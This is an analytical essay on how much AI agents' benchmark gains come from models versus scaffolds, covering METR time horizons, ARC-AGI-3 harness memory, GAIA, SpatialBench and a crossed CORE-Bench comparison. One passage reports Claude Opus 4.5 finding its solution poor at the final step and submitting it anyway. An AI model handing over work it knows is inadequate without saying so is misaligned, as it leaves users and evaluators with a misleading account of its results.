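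They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files probably contains a password. One of the longest, which takes a professional about eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks under the clock, more than 800 attempts in all, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody had a usable time, METR's researchers estimated one. Each system then tried each task about eight times, and a curve was fitted to its successes and failures:

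*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve Epoch AI uses in its index. Fitting the curve gives the horizon *h* and the slope *β*, which is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

A hypothetical system might have a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms so that each doubling of task length counts as one step. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the system has a 77% chance of success. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, which lowers the chance to 23%. The system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues found that real systems' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

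METR's scaffold has been less constant than mini-SWE-agent. Most of the models in the original study ran in Modular, a basic loop that lets the model run Python and shell commands and trims the history when it gets too long. GPT-2's context window was too small for Modular, so METR gave it a score of zero on everything except the very short tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with tools, and METR moved them to more elaborate scaffolds. In o1's scaffold, Triframe, the model writes a plan and six possible commands before every step and scores each command twice. Triframe then runs the command with the highest average score.

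More recently METR has mostly used Triframe and ReAct, a plain loop much like Modular. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR now tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold, and then runs the main test. This is fairer to a model that does badly in one particular loop, but it means the trend doesn't come from a strictly fixed scaffold.

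Two models in the series, both run in simple loops, make a cleaner comparison. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 ran in Modular in the first study, and METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in ReAct. METR (2026) puts their horizons at 3.5 minutes and 320 minutes on its enlarged set of 228 tasks. About five weeks later, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent estimates by up to about 20%. Even if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is reduced by 20%, it is still about 70 times GPT-4's.

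The overall trend is exponential, but the estimated doubling time depends on the start date. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. With the new tasks, METR estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow a little under fourfold a year at the 196-day rate and about seventeenfold at the 89-day rate, but the 89-day estimate is based on the fewest models. Changing the tasks also steepened the trend, because the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%.

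METR also has some evidence about the effect of its own software, from moving its tests from one platform, Vivaria, to another, Inspect. It ran five models on both with the original tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The other two changed little. The success rates of GPT-4o and o3 differed between the platforms by more than chance would explain, which METR took as a sign that those models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. On the new tasks, the three models it ran on both platforms had almost the same results on each. Shifts of this size could change the order of two neighbouring models, but they are small compared with a seventyfold rise.

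The transcripts give some idea of what changed. Kwa and colleagues describe a task that involved repairing a little Python code. GPT-4 Turbo introduced a misplaced backslash, failed repeatedly to fix it and gave up. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also put code in the wrong place and duplicated functions, but then rewrote the whole file and succeeded. Both models ran in the Modular scaffold, so the scaffold does not explain why only Claude recovered.

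Kwa and colleagues' count of failures is weaker evidence. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version and only 2 of 32 by o1. They attribute the difference to o1 adapting better to mistakes. But o1 ran in the Triframe scaffold, where it chose among six candidate commands at every step, and that may have prevented some of this repetition.

METR's measurements have become very uncertain for the strongest models. The 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, only five had times from human attempts. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the series provides little evidence about whether growth has slowed or sped up among the latest models.

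### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

If METR's general scaffolds limited the newer models, its chart would understate current systems and leave out any gains from Claude Code and Codex. METR tested this in February 2026 by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and comparing the results with its earlier ones for the two models in ReAct and Triframe, respectively.

METR judged the differences with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing results at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we'd expect if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards METR's own scaffold but isn't statistically significant.

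An earlier test pointed the same way. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained for programming, and less than an hour for the same model in Codex. The two runs did not use exactly the same tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Some of the failures suggest why a good commercial scaffold might do no better here. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both scaffolds are mainly for people who watch the work and step in, and nobody does this in METR's tasks. METR did not test that kind of use, so programmers may still get much more done with Claude Code than with a bare loop.

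The test has other limits:

- It covers two models. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better there, though METR doubts that its horizon would have been more than twice as long.
- Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task, and its score in Claude Code was still climbing near the end of that budget. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.
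- METR had to adapt both scaffolds to its platform, and described the results as rough around the edges. It thinks that small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, might help moderately.
- Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing there isn't one. With ranges as wide as METR's, a scaffold that lengthened horizons by a third, say, could easily escape notice.

None of this comes close to explaining the rise from 3.5 minutes to several hours. The more important limitation for the scaffold claim is that METR tested new models in the new scaffolds, but not old models. GPT-4 might have done much better in Claude Code than in Modular, and this test couldn't have detected it.

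### When the scaffold suits newer models better

A fixed scaffold may still suit some models better than others. In a bare shell, a model has to keep to a format, find its way around a file system and recover from errors without help. Developers now train models for this kind of work. If older models could program reasonably well but struggled to work in the shell, a rise in scores would reflect both better programming and a better fit (or interaction) between model and scaffold.

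Comparisons with fuller scaffolds suggest that older models did worse in minimal ones. *SWE-agent* reports that in 2024 GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on a set of 300 tasks was 10.7 percentage points higher with specially designed commands than with the ordinary shell. Guo and colleagues collect later results on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its developer's scaffold, a gap of 10.9 points. The gap was 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. In Vals AI's pairs it had disappeared or reversed. This isn't a clean trend, because the models come from different developers and some of the scores in developers' scaffolds were reported by the developers themselves, but it fits the idea that newer models need less help.

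The same figures show how much this could distort a fixed-scaffold series. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 12.1 points in mini-SWE-agent but only 9.2 in SWE-agent with its tools. The gain was about a quarter smaller in SWE-agent because that scaffold suited the older model better.

The distortion matters less over a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 63.7% with its developer's scaffold, while Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% in the hundred-line loop. The newer model is still 33 points ahead, despite its disadvantage in scaffolding. A scaffold from 2026 might have raised the older model's score further, but it would have to add a great deal to close that gap.

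Training for agent work can also let a small model beat a much larger one. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on software repair, using worked examples and reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 38.9% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about thirty times as many weights. That counts as a better model, but it doesn't mean the small model knows more about programming or would score higher on a test that needs no tools.

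A fixed scaffold can also hide progress. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran models in SWE-agent on 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) scored 54%, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) with high reasoning effort. GPT-5 scored 46%, while the older and smaller o4-mini scored 54% with low reasoning effort. Taken alone, these results seem to support the plateau claim.

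These results are weak support because GPT-5 trailed o4-mini by only four tasks, each worth two points. GPT-5 scored 46% here, while Vals AI measured 68.8% on all 500 tasks, also in SWE-agent. Chance is less likely to explain that difference, and the two setups probably differed in some setting that mattered. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of 114 minutes, about twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes.

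The oddest result on that leaderboard is the 0% scored by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Its 50 attempts cost $4.16 in total, about a third as much as those of DeepSeek V3, which solved 24% of the tasks. R1 may have failed at the scaffold's loop before its programming ability was tested. Command A may have scored only 7.8% in Vals AI's table for a similar reason, since it used about 81,000 tokens per task while most of the other models used more than half a million. A very low score in a fixed scaffold can mean that a model tried and failed to repair the software, or that it never got as far as trying.

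## Keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold

The opposite experiment runs one model in several scaffolds. It provides the critics' best evidence, because the model's score sometimes changes by 30 points or more. The largest well-documented case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. To interpret that difference, we need to know what the games require and what each scaffold lets a model remember.

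### What the games ask and how ARC Prize marks them

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of games played on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or how to win, and so has to act and watch what changes. The first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from elsewhere would help as little as possible.

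Memory matters a great deal in such games. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that a key moved a blue shape three cells left and an orange shape three cells right, and concluded that the two were mirror images. That rule helps little unless the model still has it several levels later.

The score depends on moves as well as wins. If a good human player needs *h* moves for a level and the model needs *a*, the level is worth

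*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the human, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count more than earlier ones.

The score depends on how many moves a model takes as well as which levels it finishes, so Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of games it solved. A model that finished every level but took about 26% more moves than the human baseline would score roughly the same. That baseline is also demanding. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it without having seen it before, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

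There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which it has to send to the developers' servers but doesn't publish.

### What the two harnesses keep

ARC Prize's Standard harness is close to the smallest scaffold that could play the games. At launch, its whole prompt was five short sentences instructing the model to win and to reply with an action, and explaining that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. The model gets no tools, and it keeps only the reasoning it writes in its replies. ARC Prize describes this harness as neutral between providers.

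OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. After every action, the harness discarded the model's reasoning tokens, which are not part of its reply. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 boards, but a game can take hundreds of moves.

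If a model works out the mirror rule in its reasoning but replies with only "ACTION1", it has to work the rule out again on the next move. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a series of posts from June, reports that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply this way. ARC Prize then changed the prompt to tell the model explicitly that it could carry text forward.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods of managing memory. It keeps the reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction", and it is a version of the summarize-and-restart method that programming scaffolds use.

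### Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
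| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two scores most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 35.9 points at the maximum setting to 80.5 points at the low setting. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be chance, but the differences between the harnesses are far too large to be.

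Higher effort settings usually made a run cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves and so fewer calls. The adapter runs also cost less than the Standard runs at every setting. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compares the two harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both. On these, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times as fast.

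That count also suggests that Astra left many games unfinished in the Standard harness, rather than only wasting moves there. If the count covers the 55 semi-private games at six settings, Astra succeeded in both harnesses on only about half of the 330 combinations. It solved nearly all of them in the adapter, so most of the failures must have been in the Standard runs.

### Added ability or withheld memory

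These results could mean that the adapter adds an ability Astra lacks, or that the Standard harness takes away a memory Astra has in ordinary use. Either way, the gap comes from the scaffold, but it is evidence of progress in scaffolds only if the adapter adds an ability.

The adapter contains no advice about the games, which favours the second reading. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and it trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation. A harness that deletes this reasoning after every move puts the model in a situation it was not trained for. Token use also fits this reading, since OpenAI observed that Sol thought for less time before each action once it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

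The row for no reasoning is harder to explain, because Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, yet the adapter raised its score by 61.5 points. Perhaps compaction, or having more of the history, accounts for much of the gain. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little (35.2% against 17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps. But each of these figures comes from one run, and there are no scores for preserved reasoning without compaction or for compaction without preserved reasoning.

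The first reading also has some support, because a model in the Standard harness can still remember the mirror rule by writing it down. Choosing what to write down is a skill that people use too. The adapter does this job for the model, and making up for what a model does badly is a normal purpose of a scaffold. The Standard score is therefore the one to use for judging how well a model manages its own notes.

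The second reading seems better for ordinary use. A customer who pays for Astra in Codex gets the memory, so 62.7% understates the performance available to them. The 37 points are therefore poor evidence that clever software has been making up for stalled models. They mostly measure the effect of a tester removing a feature that the developer's products already had.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, takes a similar position in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use and rejects software made for the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

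### The rise within the Standard harness

Astra gains a lot from the adapter, but the gain from one model to the next in the Standard harness is larger. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% in June. OpenAI and The Decoder both give 7.8% as GPT-5.6 Sol's official score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The best score rose by about 62 points in under six months, without the adapter's memory features.

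The test conditions were not perfectly constant. ARC Prize changed the prompt in June but did not re-test the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. The old prompt probably lowered the scores of GPT and Gemini models more than those of Claude models, which already wrote out their reasoning in their replies. The comparison from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is therefore more reliable, and scores still rise by almost 30 points across it. Opus 5 ran only at the high setting because time was short, so its best score may be higher.

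Spending also differed. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, and Opus 4.8 went slightly over. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Sol's run at maximum effort cost nearly $20,000, and Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098. A larger budget might have helped the older models a little, but ARC Prize's notes on their games suggest that money was not the main obstacle. Opus 4.7 made 295 moves in one game without identifying which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 cleared three levels of the same game, then spent about 490 moves on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another.

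Those failures could be partly due to lost memory. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning may well return to a theory it has already refuted. Some of the rise from Opus 4.8 to Astra may therefore come from better note-taking rather than better play. That would still be an improvement in the model, but users whose products already preserve the reasoning would benefit less from it.

Constantin reports that the comparison that spread after Astra's launch, including in her own outlet's coverage, was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. This comparison changes both the model and the harness. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point difference, or more than half. Sol's score in the adapter on the same games would complete the comparison, but OpenAI tested Sol's memory on different games.

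### Why OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is not comparable

OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games. It scored 13.3% in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model and the games were the same in both setups, so this is a fair test of the scaffold, and it shows that the memory effect is not limited to Astra.

The squared formula may exaggerate the change in play. A model that finished the same levels but cut its moves by a factor of about 1.7 would also nearly triple its score. But efficiency doesn't explain all of the change. In the game OpenAI chose to show, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level, and Sol solved all six levels when its memory was kept.

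The Decoder's headline, on the other hand, ranks Sol's 38.3% above Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder. The scores of models tested on both sets support the paper. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. If the same pattern holds for Opus 5, its score on the public games would be higher than 30.2%.

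Anyone can also study the public games in advance. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, to show that a perfect public score proves nothing by itself.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares its result with Opus 5's official 30.16% and credits its own software with the difference. The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, and the vendor tested its own product. Besides saving every board to a file, the software gave Opus 5 a shell to search that history and write programs. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The result is plausible, and if it holds up, it suggests that Opus 5 could understand nearly all of the public games when it had tools and records. It doesn't show how much the same software would raise the semi-private score.

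### When the scaffold contains the strategy

Some scaffolds supply ability, in the sense that they contain a person's knowledge of the task. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. The Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

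The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the board and send valid moves, so its near-zero scores weren't caused by an inability to do either. The second shows that the scaffold helped only in some games. A person had found a way of working that suited those games, and the model could follow it. This is roughly what we would expect from the scaffold claim on a benchmark whose tasks resemble those the scaffold's author had seen.

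A critic could answer that most commercial software uses scaffolds written for tasks the company knows, and that a programming tool doesn't need to play unfamiliar games. That is a good reason to value scaffolds, but tailoring them to known tasks makes a 97-point gain on one game hard to generalise. An estimate of how much scaffolding helps in general should come from tasks that the scaffold's author did not choose or study.

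### Three scaffolds on general-assistant questions

Starace set out to measure the effect more systematically. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used a benchmark whose questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He registered his hypotheses and design before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. He ran five models on 139 questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds:

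- ReAct is a plain loop, like METR's scaffold of the same name.
- Planner-Actor-Rater has the same model play three roles. The planner divides up the task, the actor carries out the parts with tools, and the rater reviews progress.
- The planner-then-executor scaffold has the model write a plan without tools, then starts a fresh prompt in which it carries out the plan.

On the harder questions, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures count crashed runs as wrong answers. A fault in the software that connects to the provider crashed many of the Claude runs, mostly in the two planning scaffolds, where Opus completed only about 80% of its attempts at the harder questions. Excluding the runs affected by the fault widens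 the gap from 14 points to 28 for Opus and from 10 to 22 for Sonnet.

Starace uses the 28-point figure in his abstract. Excluding crashes that have nothing to do with a scaffold's design makes sense. But if the crashes occurred mostly on hard questions, excluding them inflates the scores of the scaffolds that crashed. The best-minus-worst gap also tends to be too large, because three equally good scaffolds would still get different scores by chance. Still, his confidence intervals leave little doubt that the scaffold affected several models' scores on the harder questions.

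It is less clear which part of the scaffold was responsible. ReAct gave the model a web browser to operate, while the other two scaffolds gave it a search tool. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, and he acknowledges that the mismatch affects every comparison with ReAct. The difference still comes from the scaffold, but some of the apparent advantage of planning may be due to better search.

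He also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the plan, because costs in a pilot had varied unpredictably. Turning reasoning off could exaggerate the value of planning scaffolds, because asking for a written plan before any action may partly replace the reasoning a current model would normally do on its own.

More elaborate scaffolds did not always cost more. The planning scaffolds made fewer tool calls on the harder questions and recovered more often from errors. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the cheapest combination at both difficulty levels and the most accurate at the harder one. Planning did not give the advantage Starace had predicted on questions that involved reading files.

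### One model in three scaffolds for biology

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang et al., 2025) tests agents on data that record which genes are active in which parts of a tissue. Its 146 problems are steps from real analyses, such as removing poor-quality measurements or identifying cell types, and a program marks each answer. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every problem three times in each scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% interval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
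|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly modified minimal loop | 38.4% | 31.3–45.4% | 28.3% |
| Claude Code | 48.1% | 40.9–55.3% | 45.1% |
| Latch | 61.7% | 55.3–68.1% | not tested |

The minimal loop and Latch differ by 23.3 points, and their intervals are well apart. That gap is more than twice the difference between Opus and Sonnet in the minimal loop. But those two models are contemporaries from one developer, so the comparison doesn't show that scaffolds contributed more than models to progress over several years.

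LatchBio makes Latch and also built the benchmark. People who know this kind of data presumably put some of that knowledge into Latch's tools and prompts. The largest gain fits that explanation. Opus went from 21.7% to 55.8% on quality control, which requires knowing which thresholds suit which instrument. On spatial analysis, however, Claude Code scored 66.7% and Latch 57.4%, though both intervals are wide.

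Claude Code is a general programming scaffold, so its gain of 9.7 points is easier to apply elsewhere. Part of the gain may come from persistence. In the minimal loop, Opus stopped after fewer than three steps on average. Its single-step runs succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 50% for runs of six or more steps. This is only a correlation, since different problems need different numbers of steps. But Workman and colleagues found that the fuller scaffolds helped most on work with many steps and intermediate programs, where stopping early would do the most harm.

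Claude Code had no such advantage on METR's tasks or on SWE-bench Verified. A general scaffold can evidently help a model on one kind of work and make no difference on another, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain any of these gaps.

### Whether newer models need scaffolds less

If models gradually learn to do what scaffolds once did for them, the effect of changing the scaffold should shrink, and on SWE-bench Verified it appears to. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little effort to get the best out of it and 62.2% with much more, a difference of about 29 points. In the previous section's comparisons, fuller scaffolds gave later Claude models much smaller gains and Opus 4.8 none.

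This decline is partly due to the benchmark's upper limit, since a model that already solves 88.6% of the tasks can't gain 29 points from any scaffold. The comparisons also use different scaffolds, so the earliest spread may be larger just because its weakest scaffold was unusually poor.

The stronger model also gained less on SpatialBench, where scores had more room to improve. Moving from the minimal loop to Claude Code added 16.8 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 9.7 for Opus 4.5. Two models are too few to show a trend, but the result is consistent with the idea that weaker models need more help from the scaffold.

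The results on GAIA were different. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would have smaller effects on more capable models, but his results contradicted this. On the harder questions, Sonnet, the middle of the three Claude models, had the smallest gap between scaffolds when crashes counted as errors. When the affected runs were removed, Opus gained more than Sonnet from the planning scaffolds. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap of any model, while Gemini, another leading model, had one of the largest. The developer seemed to matter more than the model's rank. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, the scaffold effect was larger for newer models.

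The ARC-AGI-3 results are also evidence against a general decline in the scaffold effect. Astra was the strongest model on that benchmark, and the adapter still raised its score by at least 36 points at every effort setting. A better model may need less help with the tasks earlier models struggled with, but also be able to take on longer tasks, where losing memory makes it fail. The scaffold effect would then shrink on each old benchmark and reappear on the next one.

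### Whether scaffolds get better over time

None of these experiments directly measures progress in scaffolds. A gap between two scaffolds in use in the same year shows that one suits the work better, but scaffolds can explain a rise in scores only if people now use better ones than before.

A scaffold's age is a poor guide to its performance. ReAct dates from 2023 at the latest, yet it did as well as Claude Code in METR's test of Opus 4.5. In Starace's main analysis, it was Opus 4.7's best scaffold on the easier questions but fell behind on the harder ones. If scaffolds had improved as steeply as test scores have, a plain loop from 2023 should clearly lose in almost every comparison.

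Memory is the most likely exception. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history made a large difference to both Sol and Astra, and long tasks need some form of memory. The gain can also remain after the original scaffold is gone. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that written reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The paper predicts that the best general ideas in today's scaffolds will follow the same route, first into the model developers' own software and then into their models. A newer model in a plain loop would then score higher partly because of an idea that came from a scaffold.

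## Crossing models with scaffolds and dividing the credit

When a new model and a new scaffold arrive together, changing one at a time shows that each matters, but not how to divide the gain between them. A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold. With two models and two scaffolds, it gives four scores, one each for the old system, the new system and the two mixed pairs. These scores show how well the parts work together, but they don't always give a single answer for how much of the gain came from the model.

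### The equation for a crossed design

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the score of model *m* in scaffold *s* on one run into five parts:

*Y* = *μ* + *α<sub>m</sub>* + *β<sub>s</sub>* + *γ<sub>ms</sub>* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the average of all the scores in the grid. The model effect *α<sub>m</sub>* is the model's average score over all the scaffolds minus *μ*. The scaffold effect *β<sub>s</sub>* is the scaffold's average score over all the models minus *μ*. The interaction *γ<sub>ms</sub>* is the pair's average score minus the sum of the first three terms, so it is positive when a scaffold suits a model unusually well. The noise *ε* is the difference between one run's score and the pair's average over repeated runs. If each pair runs only once, the interaction and the noise are indistinguishable.

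When the interaction is zero, dividing the credit is easy, because the new model adds the same number of points in any scaffold. Otherwise, the gain from a new model depends on the scaffold it runs in.

### Four scores from CORE-Bench Hard

In CORE-Bench Hard, the hardest version of CORE-Bench, the agent gets a scientific paper's code and data, installs the software it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. There are 45 tasks, so each is worth 2.2 percentage points.

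The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested many models on CORE-Bench Hard using CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for the benchmark. In late 2025 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini submitted a scaffold that uses Claude Code. HAL's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists four Claude models in his scaffold, and HAL's separate pages on *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* confirm which score belongs to which scaffold. Each score comes from a single run.

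| Model | Released | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 28.9% (13 tasks) | 46.7% (21 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.1% (23 tasks) | 42.2% (19 tasks) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37.8% (17 tasks) | 62.2% (28 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.2% (19 tasks) | 77.8% (35 tasks) |

Moving from Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent to Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code raises the score by 33.3 points, or 15 tasks. The model's share of that gain depends on which change comes first, and either order gives a correct calculation. Changing the model first adds 4 tasks and changing the scaffold then adds 11, so the model's share is 27%. Changing the scaffold first adds 8 tasks and changing the model then adds 7, so the model's share is 47%.

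They differ because Claude Code adds 11 tasks for the newer model and only 8 for the older one. Those three extra tasks appear only when both parts are new, so whichever part changes last gets the credit for them. (The equation spreads the three tasks over the four pairs, as an interaction of plus or minus 0.75 in each.)

The usual solution is to average over both orders. The model gets credit for (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 tasks, or 12.2 points, and the scaffold for (11 + 8)/2 = 9.5 tasks, or 21.1 points. The equation gives the same answer, since Sonnet 4.5 averages 50.0% over the two scaffolds and Sonnet 4 averages 37.8%, a difference of 12.2 points.

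Game theorists call this rule the Shapley value and use it to divide earnings among partners who achieve more together than separately. It treats the two parts alike, and the shares add up to the whole gain. But it splits the interaction equally only because nothing in the scores favours another split. For a company that already used Claude Code and was considering the newer model, the relevant gain would be 7 tasks, not the average of 5.5.

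This pair only just supports the scaffold claim. Switching only the scaffold to Claude Code gains the old model 8 of the 15 tasks, slightly more than half, while switching only the model gains 4. If Sonnet 4 had solved one task fewer in Claude Code, the scaffold's share would have been below half. CORE-Agent was also the testers' own tool rather than an earlier version of Claude Code, so this isn't quite a comparison of an old scaffold with a new one.

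### When the parts work only together

With Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet 4.5, the gain from changing both the model and the scaffold grows to 22 tasks, or 48.9 points, over Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent. The new model adds 6 tasks in CORE-Agent and 14 in Claude Code, an average of 10 tasks, or 22.2 points. The new scaffold adds 8 tasks with Sonnet 4 and 16 with Opus 4.5, an average of 12 tasks, or 26.7 points. Either change alone produces less than half of the gain, and 8 of the 22 tasks come from the interaction between model and scaffold.

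The result is even stranger starting from Opus 4.1, which solved 23 tasks in CORE-Agent. Changing only the model or only the scaffold lowers the score to 19, but changing both raises it to 35. Whichever change comes first therefore loses 4 tasks, and the second then adds 16. Averaging over the two orders credits each change with 6 tasks, though neither produced a gain alone. Reporting all four scores is more informative here than dividing the credit.

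The HAL team was surprised too. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. HAL had planned to compare models in one standard scaffold, assuming that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled. This result made the team doubt that assumption.

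According to HAL's pages *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, both models scored 33.3% in a third scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent, which HAL uses on many benchmarks. Opus 4.5 therefore solved 7 more tasks than Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, 2 more in CORE-Agent and the same number in the Generalist Agent. Someone who tested only in the Generalist Agent might have concluded that Anthropic's models had stopped improving that autumn.

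### How much the CORE-Bench figures can bear

Small choices change these shares. HAL also ran the two Sonnet models in CORE-Agent with more reasoning, and they scored 33.3% and 44.4%. The team's post compares Claude Code with these higher scores. With them, the model's averaged share of the gain from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is 46% instead of 37%.

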